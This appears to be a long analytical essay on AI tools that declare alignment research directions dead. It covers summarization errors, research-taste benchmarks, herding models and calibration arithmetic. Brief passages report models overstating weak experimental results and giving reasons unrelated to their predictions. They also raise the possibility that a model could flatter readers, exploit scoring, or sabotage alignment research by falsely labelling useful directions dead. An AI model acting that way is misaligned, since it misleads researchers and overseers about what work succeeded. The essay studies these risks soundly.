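The strength of a test is the hardest part to supply. One way to estimate it is to run the procedure on cases where it should succeed, as in the table. Nine successes in ten runs suggest that the test misses a working method about 10% of the time. But ten runs give only a rough estimate, and a planted signal may be easier to find than a real one. The planted signal here also provides no evidence about the 56 untested layers, so the result is strong evidence about the four tested layers but only weak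 evidence about the whole idea.

Explaining why a method fails can be more useful than showing that it fails. Karl and colleagues point to a 1994 study of why recurrent networks, which process data in sequence, were so hard to train. It found that the learning signal faded as it passed back through earlier steps. In 1997, other researchers introduced a design that addressed this weakness.

Some evidence also suggests that AI agents benefit from structured reports. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, had one agent turn each failed attempt into a record with stated limits. Another agent had to accept or reject the relevant records before proposing its next experiment. Agents with these records did better than agents without them while processing less text, and solved some problems in mathematical physics that none of the others could. The option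 to reject a record is important because an agent that had to obey every record would also have to obey the false ones.

### The case against making everyone report

Lee argues that not writing up failures used to make sense, because finding a report of one took more work than trying the idea again. Language models can now search so quickly that this reason has largely disappeared. This favors publishing more failures, but Lee does not want researchers to publish all of them, and warns that a flood of low-effort reports could be worse than the current lack of reports.

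Suppose ten careless teams try the direction with the 30% chance, and each runs a test so poor that it would almost certainly fail whether or not the direction works. Their failures should not change that estimate. But a tool that counted each failure as an independent result from the weak test would lower the estimate to less than 1 in 1,000.

Counting reports does not solve the problem. Nissen and colleagues describe tests that rarely give false positives but often miss real effects. With such tests, three successes and four failures are strong evidence that a claim is true, while a single failure is mild evidence that it is false. A tool that subtracted failures from successes would give both cases the same score, minus one.

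Reporting also takes time from busy people. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry for alignment experiments, linked to a venue that would publish the results regardless of outcome. The post points out that a failure is almost no evidence unless the team was competent, so the work would need review, and the best reviewers may have better uses for their time. Some research would stay private, and the resulting gaps in the registry could point newcomers toward dangerous topics. The post concludes that the registry is probably not worth building. It suggests public encouragement from well-known researchers and small grants for writing up negative results instead.

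AI could remove some of the work of reporting negative results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems doing research can summarize their failures automatically and with little effort. These summaries may also be necessary, because systems built on similar models are likely to pursue the same ideas and run into the same dead ends. But automatic summaries make reports easier to write without making the tests any stronger, so they could add to the already large number of careless results.

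Rewarding researchers for reporting negative results can also backfire. Karl and colleagues want conferences to encourage researchers to discuss what did not work, but not to score papers higher for it, because some researchers would then invent "fake failures".

Expensive experiments are the best candidates for a stricter rule, because few other teams can repeat a training run that took months, and writing it up adds little to its cost. A commenter on the Alignment Journal's announcement suggested something like registered reports for costly computational work, which would let reviewers see the plan and ask for a stronger test before the run starts.

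## How accurately language models summarize evidence and predict research outcomes

A careful report of a failed experiment helps only if its readers, many of which are now language models, understand it correctly. Before a tool can reasonably label a research direction dead, it has to summarize what the papers found, recognize when later results contradict earlier claims, and predict whether more work would be productive. Each ability needs its own test, because a model that summarizes a paper perfectly may still be unable to predict whether the next experiment will succeed.

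### Summaries that claim too much

A summary overgeneralizes when it drops a limit that the original study put on its conclusion. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for overgeneralization. Most models drew broader conclusions than the original texts, even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

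These rates may be out of date, because much better models have come out since. But newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so the better models may still have the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend testing models for the problem and lowering the "temperature", which controls how random a model's word choices are.

Even at the lowest of these rates, 26%, a tool that summarizes ten papers on a research direction has about a 95% chance of overgeneralizing in at least one summary (1 − 0.74¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. These errors can make a direction look better or worse, because a model can exaggerate a success as easily as a failure. The wiki's short summary of SAEs made them look worse by describing one task as several.

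Summaries also contain plain mistakes. Mule and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of thousands of methods from the full papers. When people checked the descriptions in the test set, about 4% left out something necessary and about 8% contained errors, some of them trivial. One description of a simple system included a component that its inventors had never used, so anyone relying on that description would have judged a method that nobody had tried.

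A model's accuracy also depends on how much of each paper it reads. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 summaries of related papers and asked which of two ideas would work better. It was right 42% of the time with no papers, 39% with summaries based on abstracts alone, and 53% with summaries of the full papers. The abstracts also made it favor older ideas. A tool that reads only abstracts to save money may therefore predict no better than one that reads no papers.

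### Recognizing a contradiction

Citation indexes such as scite use machine learning to classify citations by whether the citing passage supports the earlier work, contrasts with it or only mentions it. These categories are a useful start, but a paper can contradict part of another and confirm the rest. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen steered models using better-labeled SAE features. Their results undermined the earlier evidence that SAEs steer badly, but confirmed that prompting works better. Classifying that citation as either "supporting" or "contrasting" would mislead a reader who saw only the category.

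Language models can also mistake the losing method in a comparison for the winner. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract the winners of comparisons from published papers, then had students check its work. Its most common mistake was confusing metrics where higher is better with metrics where lower is better. For attacks on AI systems, whether a high success rate is good depends on whether the paper proposes an attack or a defense. Alignment papers often report such rates, so a tool with this fault could record a working defense as a failure. New reviewers found errors in 11% of a sample the students had corrected, and it took four rounds of checking to bring this down to 2.5%.

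Probably only a small minority of citations contradict the work they cite, which makes accuracy figures misleading. If 5 in 100 do, software that never reports a contradiction is right 95% of the time.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to judge whether later papers matched earlier forecasts. For one set of forecasts, the models agreed in 95% of cases, partly because most of the papers did not match. They scored only 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In an earlier version of the study, eight human judges also had low agreement, scoring 0.135 on a similar scale.

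Retractions are easier to find because journals announce them and databases list them. But they are of limited use in alignment, where researchers publish much of their work as preprints and forum posts, which they can correct without formal notice. For example, a tool that checked only lists of retracted papers would have missed the error in the first prover-estimator proof, which is acknowledged in a footnote to a later version.

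### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen and colleagues asked models to predict which of two methods had done better in published experiments. They took both methods from the same paper so that the experimental conditions matched. The winner was the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Each model read the research goal and descriptions of both methods, with the results removed. It answered twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and got credit only if it picked the winner both times.

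Every test pair included a method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorized the answer. Wen and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up related papers.

Mule and colleagues took their pairs from public leaderboards and trained a far smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The first three rows of the table are from Wen and colleagues, and the last two are from Mule and colleagues.

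| Source of the ideas | Pairs | Best specially trained model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference papers | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.9% (GPT-4.1) |
| Hard examples from language research | 45 | 64.4% | – |
| Unpublished ideas for prompting models | 33 | 63.6% | – |
| Language leaderboards | 869 | 77.1% | 61.1% (GPT-5) |
| Leaderboards in other fields | 705 | 49.1% | 46.0% (GPT-5) |

A model that guessed separately each time would score 25%, since both guesses have to be right, while one that always kept its first guess would score 50%. GPT-4.1's 51.9% could therefore mean that its answers were consistent but no better than chance, or that it had some useful knowledge but often changed its answer when the order changed.

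Twenty-five human experts, five for each topic, also judged the 45 hard pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the best experts on each topic, chosen afterward, were right on 27 in total (60%). The trained model got 29 right, only two more than the best experts. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, less than a funder would normally spend on a proposal.

Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to an older one, so a model could score well on published results just by working out which method was newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead the model to pick them either. The model was biased toward specialized ideas, though, and was right 81% of the time when the more specialized idea won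 but only 62% when it lost.

The 33 unpublished ideas are a better test for triage, because researchers had run the experiments and recorded the results whether or not the ideas worked. The model got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

The small model's results show that this skill can be narrow. The model easily beat GPT-5 when Mule and colleagues tested it on ideas from the same leaderboards and years as its training data. Its lead almost disappeared on newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. That test included near-ties, which the main test had left out, so harder questions may explain some of the drop. The small model scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, which is good for its size but below the 77% scored by the model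 trained for them.

Neither group got reliable explanations for the predictions. When Wen and colleagues trained their model to write out its reasoning, accuracy fell to 48%. Mule and colleagues kept accuracy above 70%, but one version of their model stopped giving reasons during training. When they penalized short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another version often gave "more recent" as its reason for preferring an idea, although the descriptions contained no dates. So if a tool labels a research direction dead and gives a sensible reason, that reason may have had nothing to do with the label.

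Picking the better of two methods is also easier than deciding whether a whole direction deserves more work. But suppose a tool were equally accurate at both, and one direction in ten deserved more work. At 77% accuracy, about 3.2% of its "dead" labels would be wrong, which is below the 4.8% limit from the earlier example with twenty-to-one losses. At 64%, roughly the accuracy on unpublished ideas, 5.9% would be wrong, and the labels would do more harm than good. If three directions in ten deserved more work, about 11% of even the more accurate tool's "dead" labels would be wrong.

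### Forecasting what a field will study

Li, Tang and colleagues tested whether models can predict what researchers will work on. They gave a model the papers on a machine-learning topic up to a certain date and asked for five ideas. Another model then compared the ideas with papers from the next few months. They ran 624 trials, one for each combination of 52 topics and 12 dates.

At least one of GPT-4.1's ideas matched a later paper in 49% of trials when it worked from recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first condensed recent papers into a paragraph. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 95% with the paragraph method, but its ideas were vaguer. Another model rated how broad each idea in a sample was, without seeing the later papers. The broadest ideas had matched 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%. Li, Tang and colleagues could not tell how much of Qwen's advantage came from vagueness.

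Even a precise match shows only that somebody wrote a paper on the idea, and Li, Tang and colleagues say that it does not measure scientific value. At the start of 2024, a forecaster would have been right to expect many papers on SAEs, but still would not have known how SAEs would compare with linear probes. In the early 1970s, a forecaster could have correctly expected little American work on neural networks, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that neural networks had no future.

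*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, a test that uses how quickly papers gain citations as a stand-in for research taste, meaning good judgment about what to work on. A tool trained on such a measure could dismiss an unfashionable direction and be marked correct for as long as the direction stayed unfashionable.

### Choosing experiments and reporting the results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model decides which experiments to run when given a research problem, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A second model, the same one every time, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

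Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so low accuracy figures for older models are weak evidence of what current models can do in this type of work.

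Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with fast, clear scoring. In a variation on four tasks, they did not tell the models how they would score the work. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had known the scoring method. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. But the variation is closer to much of alignment research, where people often disagree about what counts as progress.

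They also asked models to predict the score of each of 1,173 experiments from its description and the results of earlier experiments. They estimate that models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply guessing that the score won't change and the unavoidable error from random variation. If progress continued at the same rate, models would close 90% of the gap by about 2030.

The people with the strongest attempts first measured how much the results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A tool with the same habit could declare a research direction dead because of one unlucky run.

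TasteVal does not test whether models can choose which problems are worth solving. Labeling a research direction dead means making that judgment, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that models may be improving at it more slowly.

Models have also done worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to match a training method from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

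The models' write-ups overstated these results, which is a problem for the earlier proposal that AI systems should write up their own failures automatically. If the systems describe weak results as successes, the published record will contain many more reports but may be no more accurate about what failed.

### Judging alignment proposals

The closest test to alignment triage is *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), which is unrelated to TasteVal. They had a model write 135 research proposals on AI safety and asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that a researcher preferred.

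Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models scored close to 50%, so they may have been guessing. Because the test is small, its scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way and can't be used to rank the models reliably.

The human figure of 77% needs just as much care, because it describes how well people do on the clearest cases. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in twos and revise their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68% where the person judging felt strongly confident, but was 49% over all judgments. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

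The models were sensitive to things that should not matter. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

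A model can also agree with researchers and be wrong. If most researchers undervalue a direction, a model scores better on this test by undervaluing it too. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers wrote that nobody knows how well good judgment about research with checkable results applies to research without them.

A tool that reports what would reopen a dead direction also has to propose the right experiments. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* describes a small test of this, in which models saw only the main finding of each of four alignment papers and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments at a time. Between them, seven models proposed all eight of the hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven hidden experiments in another. Bigger models had no clear advantage.

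A model can miss the hidden experiments and still suggest good ones. A commenter who had built a similar test said that many different next steps could have been justified for one paper, which made it hard to grade the models' ideas. The commenter also worried about the small number of papers.

### When no experiment can settle the question

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses why some alignment research is so hard to evaluate. Some researchers try to improve a number, and anyone can see whether it has improved. Much of what he calls empirical alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with more experiments. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about future AI systems, people can only think and argue.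 Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of evaluating ordinary science but a weak record with conceptual research, because disagreements about it are so common and last so long.

He lists the original debate proposal as conceptual work and notes that such work can become testable later. By 2026, research on debate had raised several kinds of questions.

| Question about debate | How to check an answer | Closest test of models |
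|---|---|---|
| Does training with a critic improve accuracy in mathematics? | Compare the scores | Picking the better of two methods |
| Why did the judge favor long critiques? | Run more experiments | Choosing experiments in TasteVal |
| Can better rules alone make debate efficient for unstable arguments? | Check the proof that they can't | Checking formal proofs |
| Do most important questions have stable arguments? | Think and argue, for now | None with known answers |

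A tool's success at picking methods is some reason to trust its answer to the first question, but very little for the last. To declare debate dead, someone would have to answer the last question, or at least show that the answer doesn't matter.

Supporters of these tools can reply that human reviewers get no better feedback. A grantmaker who rejects a conceptual agenda rarely finds out what it would have achieved. Carlsmith acknowledges that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgment a model should match. The researchers in TASTE hardly agreed at first even about empirical proposals, and the experts Wen and colleagues recruited did no better than chance by majority vote on questions with objective answers. One busy expert would not necessarily give a better verdict than a model.

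This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human verdicts are safe, but it doesn't make a model's verdicts more accurate. Carlsmith also points out that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research. They may have less evidence of this for a model, which could have learned to flatter its readers or exploit the scoring. For much of the essay, he sets aside the possibility that a model might deliberately sabotage alignment research. One simple way to do that would be to falsely label useful directions dead.

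Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He finds current models helpful for thinking through conceptual questions, and notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. His plan is to automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to develop and test better ways of checking AI judgments, including judgments about conceptual work. For tools that declare research directions dead, this would mean starting with narrow claims that an experiment can settle, and leaving conceptual agendas until people can check the tool's verdicts on them.

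## How a shared verdict changes what researchers study

Even a tool that made only narrow claims could change a whole field if enough people relied on it. Economists and philosophers have identified several ways a group can abandon a good idea, and most don't require anyone to reason badly.

### Why a perfect learner can give up too early

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a firm that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. The firm can find out only by charging a price and counting sales, and it loses money whenever it tries a bad one. Rothschild treated this as a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. According to the American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005*, he showed that even a firm that experiments in the best possible way may settle on the wrong price and never learn from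 the mistake.

In an invented example, a funder can pay for an established method, which succeeds in 50% of projects, or a new one, which succeeds in either 70% or 30%. The funder considers the two rates for the new method equally likely. The funder pays for one project per round and values a success in each round 10% less than one in the round before.

Each success with the new method multiplies the odds that it is better by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. The best policy is to keep funding it until failures outnumber successes by two. By then the chance that it is better is about 16%, and the expected loss from another try exceeds what the funder might gain. The funder then returns to the established method. Results from that method carry no information about the new one, so the funder never gets a reason to reverse the decision.

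If the new method is better, its failures will still outnumber its successes by two at some point with probability (3/7)², or about 18%, so even a funder who makes no mistakes has that chance of abandoning it. A more patient funder, who values each success only 1% less than one a round earlier, would wait until failures led by four and would abandon the better method about 3% of the time. Francetich and Kreps (2023) note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that in problems like this the chance of abandoning the better option never disappears as long as people discount future rewards. The reason, as Loginova and Taylor (2006) put it in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, is the opportunity cost of experimenting.

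A tool that wrongly labels a research direction dead isn't necessarily badly made. But the right time to stop pursuing a direction depends on how patient the decision-maker is. A foundation with a three-year program should stop sooner than a field that could use the result for decades, so a single label can't suit both.

### Following other people's choices

Funders also learn from one another. In 1992, economists working independently published two papers on information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence.

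Suppose many funders consider the same research direction one after another. Each studies it privately and reaches a judgment that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them, and they follow their own judgment when the evidence is evenly balanced. Once there are two more refusals than approvals, a funder who privately likes the direction has one favorable judgment against two unfavorable ones, and also refuses. Later funders learn nothing about that funder's own judgment from the refusal, so they are all in the same position and refuse too.

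The chance that such a cascade ends in the wrong choice is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%, however many funders join it. A group of 100 funders who pooled their private judgments and followed the majority would be wrong less than one time in 10,000.

Labeling a research direction dead can by itself start a cascade if readers trust the label more than their own judgment. The label can also reinforce itself. When funders leave because of it, publications decline, and the label will seem confirmed if the tool treats that decline as new evidence.

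### When everyone sees every result

Researchers can abandon a good option even when they share their evidence as well as their choices, which is the obvious remedy for cascades. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* starts with four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists test it. The treatment is better, but both experiments happen to come out slightly against it, which has a 16% chance. When all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 46%, so nobody tests the treatment again and the group never learns that it is better. If that researcher had seen only one of the results, their estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and they would have run another experiment.

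Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, every researcher knows how well the old method works, and the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, researchers use the method they think is better, then update their beliefs from their own results and those of the people they are connected to. A run ends when everyone has returned to the old method or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

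Groups found the better method more often in a ring, where each researcher sees only two neighbors' results, than in a fully connected network. With ten researchers, the ring succeeded about 97% of the time and the full network about 89%, though the full network was much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six researchers and found that the share of possible connections in use predicted success better than any other common measure. In a dense network, a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once. When only one researcher was still using the new method, a fully connected group of six was almost three times as likely as a group in the most reliable network to abandon it entirely in the next round.

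A tool that gathers every result and gives everyone the same summary makes a field resemble the fully connected network. In Zollman's simulations, unequal connections made no difference once density was taken into account. Bala and Goyal found that adding a small group whom everybody watches can mislead an endless line of people who would otherwise find the truth, which might suggest that the danger lies in having one source at the center. On Zollman's model, though, replacing one popular tool with three would not help if all three drew on the same papers and reached their readers equally quickly.

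### How far the result reaches

The model's new method succeeded only slightly more often than the old one, 50.1% of the time compared with 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations with other values. With six researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and effectively vanished at 53%. The advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the full network found the better method 99.12% of the time in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

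Sharing less therefore helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data per round and little difference between the options. Much of alignment looks like that, with teams of four or ten people running a handful of noisy experiments. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn against drawing advice from the model this way, because nobody can match its settings to a real field, and how much two theories differ is what researchers are trying to discover. Changes to the model can also reverse the result. Well-connected groups do better if their members sometimes try the option they think is worse, or if some members are biased and others need protection from them.

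Across these models, a community does better if its members disagree for a while before they settle. Rosenstock and colleagues would prolong disagreement by collecting more data or exploring more, and they consider hiding results a poor recommendation. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever preserves disagreement can also delay agreement on a theory that works. Zollman (2025) now concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members believe.

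Real cases of a shared verdict changing what researchers study are also hard to find. Philosophers often cite the decades doctors took to accept that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer had reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients, but the medical literature of the time does not support the claim that his study was decisive in the delay.

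### A label that prevents its own test

In all these examples, people stop learning because their current actions give the same result whether or not they were right. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, show this with a seller who has two theories about demand. Under one, the share of customers who buy at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p, and under the other it is 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, half of customers buy under both theories. A seller who settles on that price can serve customers forever without finding out which theory is true.

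An abandoned research direction produces no successes, whether or not it is promising. If researchers abandoned it because an AI tool declared it dead, the lack of results should therefore not change estimates of how promising it is.

If researchers rarely retest directions that a tool has labeled dead, they will underestimate its error rate. Suppose a tool labels 100 directions dead and is wrong about 10. If researchers retest only one in 20, and each test misses a good direction half the time, they can expect to find 10 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 0.25 errors. The tool would appear to be wrong about 0.25% of its labels, when it is actually wrong about 10%. If they had tested all 100 directions, they would have found about five errors. The tool therefore looks more accurate the more researchers follow its labels, and if its developers train the next version on the published record, that version will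 repeat the undetected errors as established facts.

### Why a correct ranking can still do harm

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a field may do better if some of its members pursue a theory they think is less likely to be true, because each extra person adds less to a theory that many people are already working on.

Suppose six teams want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two approaches can work. The favored approach has a 70% chance of being the right one, and the other has 30%. Each team on the right approach has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem.

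| Teams on the favored approach | Teams on the other | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 68.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 82.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.5% |

A tool that told everyone the first approach was more promising would be right. But if all six teams acted on it, they would be much less likely to succeed than if two had ignored it, because the sixth team on the first approach adds about one percentage point to the chance of success, while the first team on the other adds 15.

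Kitcher thought ambition could correct some of this, because a scientist in a crowded field has to share the credit. If the teams on the winning approach split a prize equally, one of the six would gain by switching, but a second would not, so the field would end up at 82.8%. Zollman objects that this relies on the hope of a reward leading people to work on theories they believe are wrong. In the sparse networks, everyone pursues the theory they think is best, and the variety comes from differences in the evidence they have seen. A shared tool removes that source of variety. A funder who follows the tool's ranking also removes the one Kitcher relied on, because a team can't switch to an approach that nobody will pay for.

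### Evidence from practice

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans looked for signs of narrowing in 41.3 million natural science papers, in a study published in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists who followed up the same work engaged with each other 22% less.

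Their explanation is that AI draws people toward subjects that already have plenty of data. This fits the worry that a tool can help each scientist while narrowing science as a whole. But the comparison was not an experiment, and people who like data-rich subjects may be more likely to adopt AI. The narrowing is also modest. Most of the AI in these papers analyzed data or made predictions rather than telling researchers which directions to give up, so the study is only indirect evidence about the effects of labeling directions dead.

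There is closer evidence that officials will act on a chatbot's short answer. In April 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities canceled more than 1,400 grants. According to depositions in a lawsuit brought by the American Council of Learned Societies and other scholarly groups, a member of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The prompt specified a reply of fewer than 120 characters, starting with "yes" or "no".

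That label concerned politics, not the prospects of the research, and the people using it already wanted to make cuts. They might have canceled many of the same grants without a chatbot. Still, the chatbot took a summary and returned one word with a brief reason, and its answers helped decide who lost money. A label declaring a research direction dead could influence funding decisions in the same way. There seems to be no documented case of an alignment funder dropping a direction because of a tool's verdict.

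### Fashions in alignment

Alignment researchers were complaining about herding before there were AI tools that declare research directions dead. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth argues that the field favors problems that are easy to make progress on over those most likely to matter. The post imagines two researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to report what it knows, learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate and has results to show, so he continues and funders keep paying him. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

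Wentworth allows that researchers could be studying the right problems, but he assumes they mostly aren't and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His post therefore offers a plausible mechanism without showing how much harm the mechanism has done. A tool that graded directions by tractability would strengthen that mechanism, though. Alice's problem is the one ARC works on, and the Longterm Wiki graded it "Low".

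Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a more personal history in *What just happened?* (2026). Around the time OpenAI was founded, many alignment researchers began to favor practical experiments on the kind of AI companies were already building. Ngo thinks the original arguments for this were serious, but that people soon accepted almost any argument that a project would make AI go better on balance, even when the project mainly made models more capable. Work on training models from human feedback, for example, was meant as a first step toward more principled ways of overseeing AI, but Ngo thinks researchers mostly never took the next step. Ngo blames a wish for influence, money and prestige, and a reluctance to criticize powerful people, and admits to sharing both.

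In the comments, a researcher from a group called ACS says the group resisted this pressure. In early 2023 it discussed several ways to get more out of language models, decided not to publish them, and kept working on a theory of agents made up of other agents. According to the researcher, the group got almost no credit for this restraint and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The researcher is an interested party, but a count of recent publications would not reveal this kind of pressure.

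On the opposing reading, researchers changed direction because the evidence changed. Ngo concedes that Paul Christiano, whose writing did most to justify the practical approach, was right on two large questions. AI has advanced more gradually than Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI first predicted, and it has come much closer to human-level intelligence without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. Anthropic argued similarly in its first paper, which Ngo quotes, that researchers used to lack general-purpose AI systems to study. It said that once they had them, anyone who avoided tackling the problem directly needed "a good excuse for not doing so". MIRI's own retreat from its research also supports this reading.

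This reading explains well why so many people took up experiments. It is a weaker reason for giving up theory, because the arrival of language models made experiments possible but did not show that theory had failed. Ngo, for instance, now wants to use agent foundations to align ordinary neural networks, a combination that the two camps had largely overlooked in their debate. Ngo's preference for deep theory is a reason to treat the history with some care, just as a company's interest in building models is a reason to treat its arguments with care.

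Some organizations deliberately pay for less popular work. AE Studio began funding neglected alignment approaches with profits from its software consultancy because it thought researchers had explored few of the possible directions and the dominant ones might be dead ends. Its first list of ten ideas included studying how the brain produces empathy and using brain-computer interfaces to help alignment researchers think. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that also invites researchers from fields such as economics and complexity theory.

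Kitcher's argument partly supports such funds. The first team on an unpopular approach can be worth far more than one more team on a popular one, but only if the approach has a reasonable chance of working. Neglect alone isn't evidence that it does, and some of AE Studio's ideas may be neglected because other people looked at them and saw a problem.

### Using a tool to widen a field

The same software that ranks directions could help people find overlooked ones. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described abnormalities in the same blood properties in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which reduces circulation to the fingers. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial later found a benefit for some patients.

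Language models make it much easier to search for overlooked results in old papers. In October 2025, mathematicians using GPT-5 found published solutions to about ten problems that a website of Paul Erdős's problems had listed as open. The labels were wrong because nobody had connected the problems with the papers that solved them, sometimes in different terms. An "open" label encourages people to keep trying, so such errors tend to be found eventually. Searching for work that contradicts a "dead" label would be more valuable, because few people would otherwise look.

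In alignment, a tool could list the obstacle that stalled each dormant direction and search new papers for signs that it has been overcome. Assistance games stalled because researchers could solve only tiny examples, so such a tool should have flagged the 2025 Minecraft assistant. The search would have to include other fields, because the most extreme "sleeping beauties" (papers ignored for years before being widely cited) drew most of their citations from outside their own fields. AE Studio has proposed analyzing a large collection of alignment writing to find areas that few people are working on. This would show funders how many people work on each area, which most rankings leave out.

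Even a tool like this could lead too many researchers to work on the same forgotten idea if it recommended that idea to everyone. In the six-team example, the field does best when two teams work on the less likely approach. If all six did, their chance of success would fall to about 30%.

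## How to calibrate a tool that reports on research directions

A tool with accurate labels can still cause harm if people use the labels for the wrong decision. In an invented example, researchers have abandoned 100 directions, 20 of which are worth more work. A tool labels 75 of the 100 "dead", including 72 of the 80 that aren't worth more work and 3 of the 20 that are. So 3 of its 75 "dead" labels (4%) are false.

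Dropping all 75 labeled directions, as many funders would, can be a mistake. Suppose a small test costs 1 unit and always recognizes a good direction, and a success is worth 50. Testing a labeled direction is then worth 0.04 × 50 = 2 units on average, twice what it costs. The 25 unlabeled directions include 17 good ones, so testing one of them is worth 34 units on average. Funders should test the unlabeled directions first and then the labeled ones, using the labels to order the tests rather than to close directions.

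### When closing makes sense

As in the earlier example with twenty-to-one losses, closing a direction is right only if the share of "dead" labels that are false, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of a test, which is 1 unit here. This table shows that product for different error rates and payoffs.

| Share of dead labels that are false | Success worth 10 | Success worth 50 | Success worth 200 |
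|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4% | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 1 | 5 | 20 |

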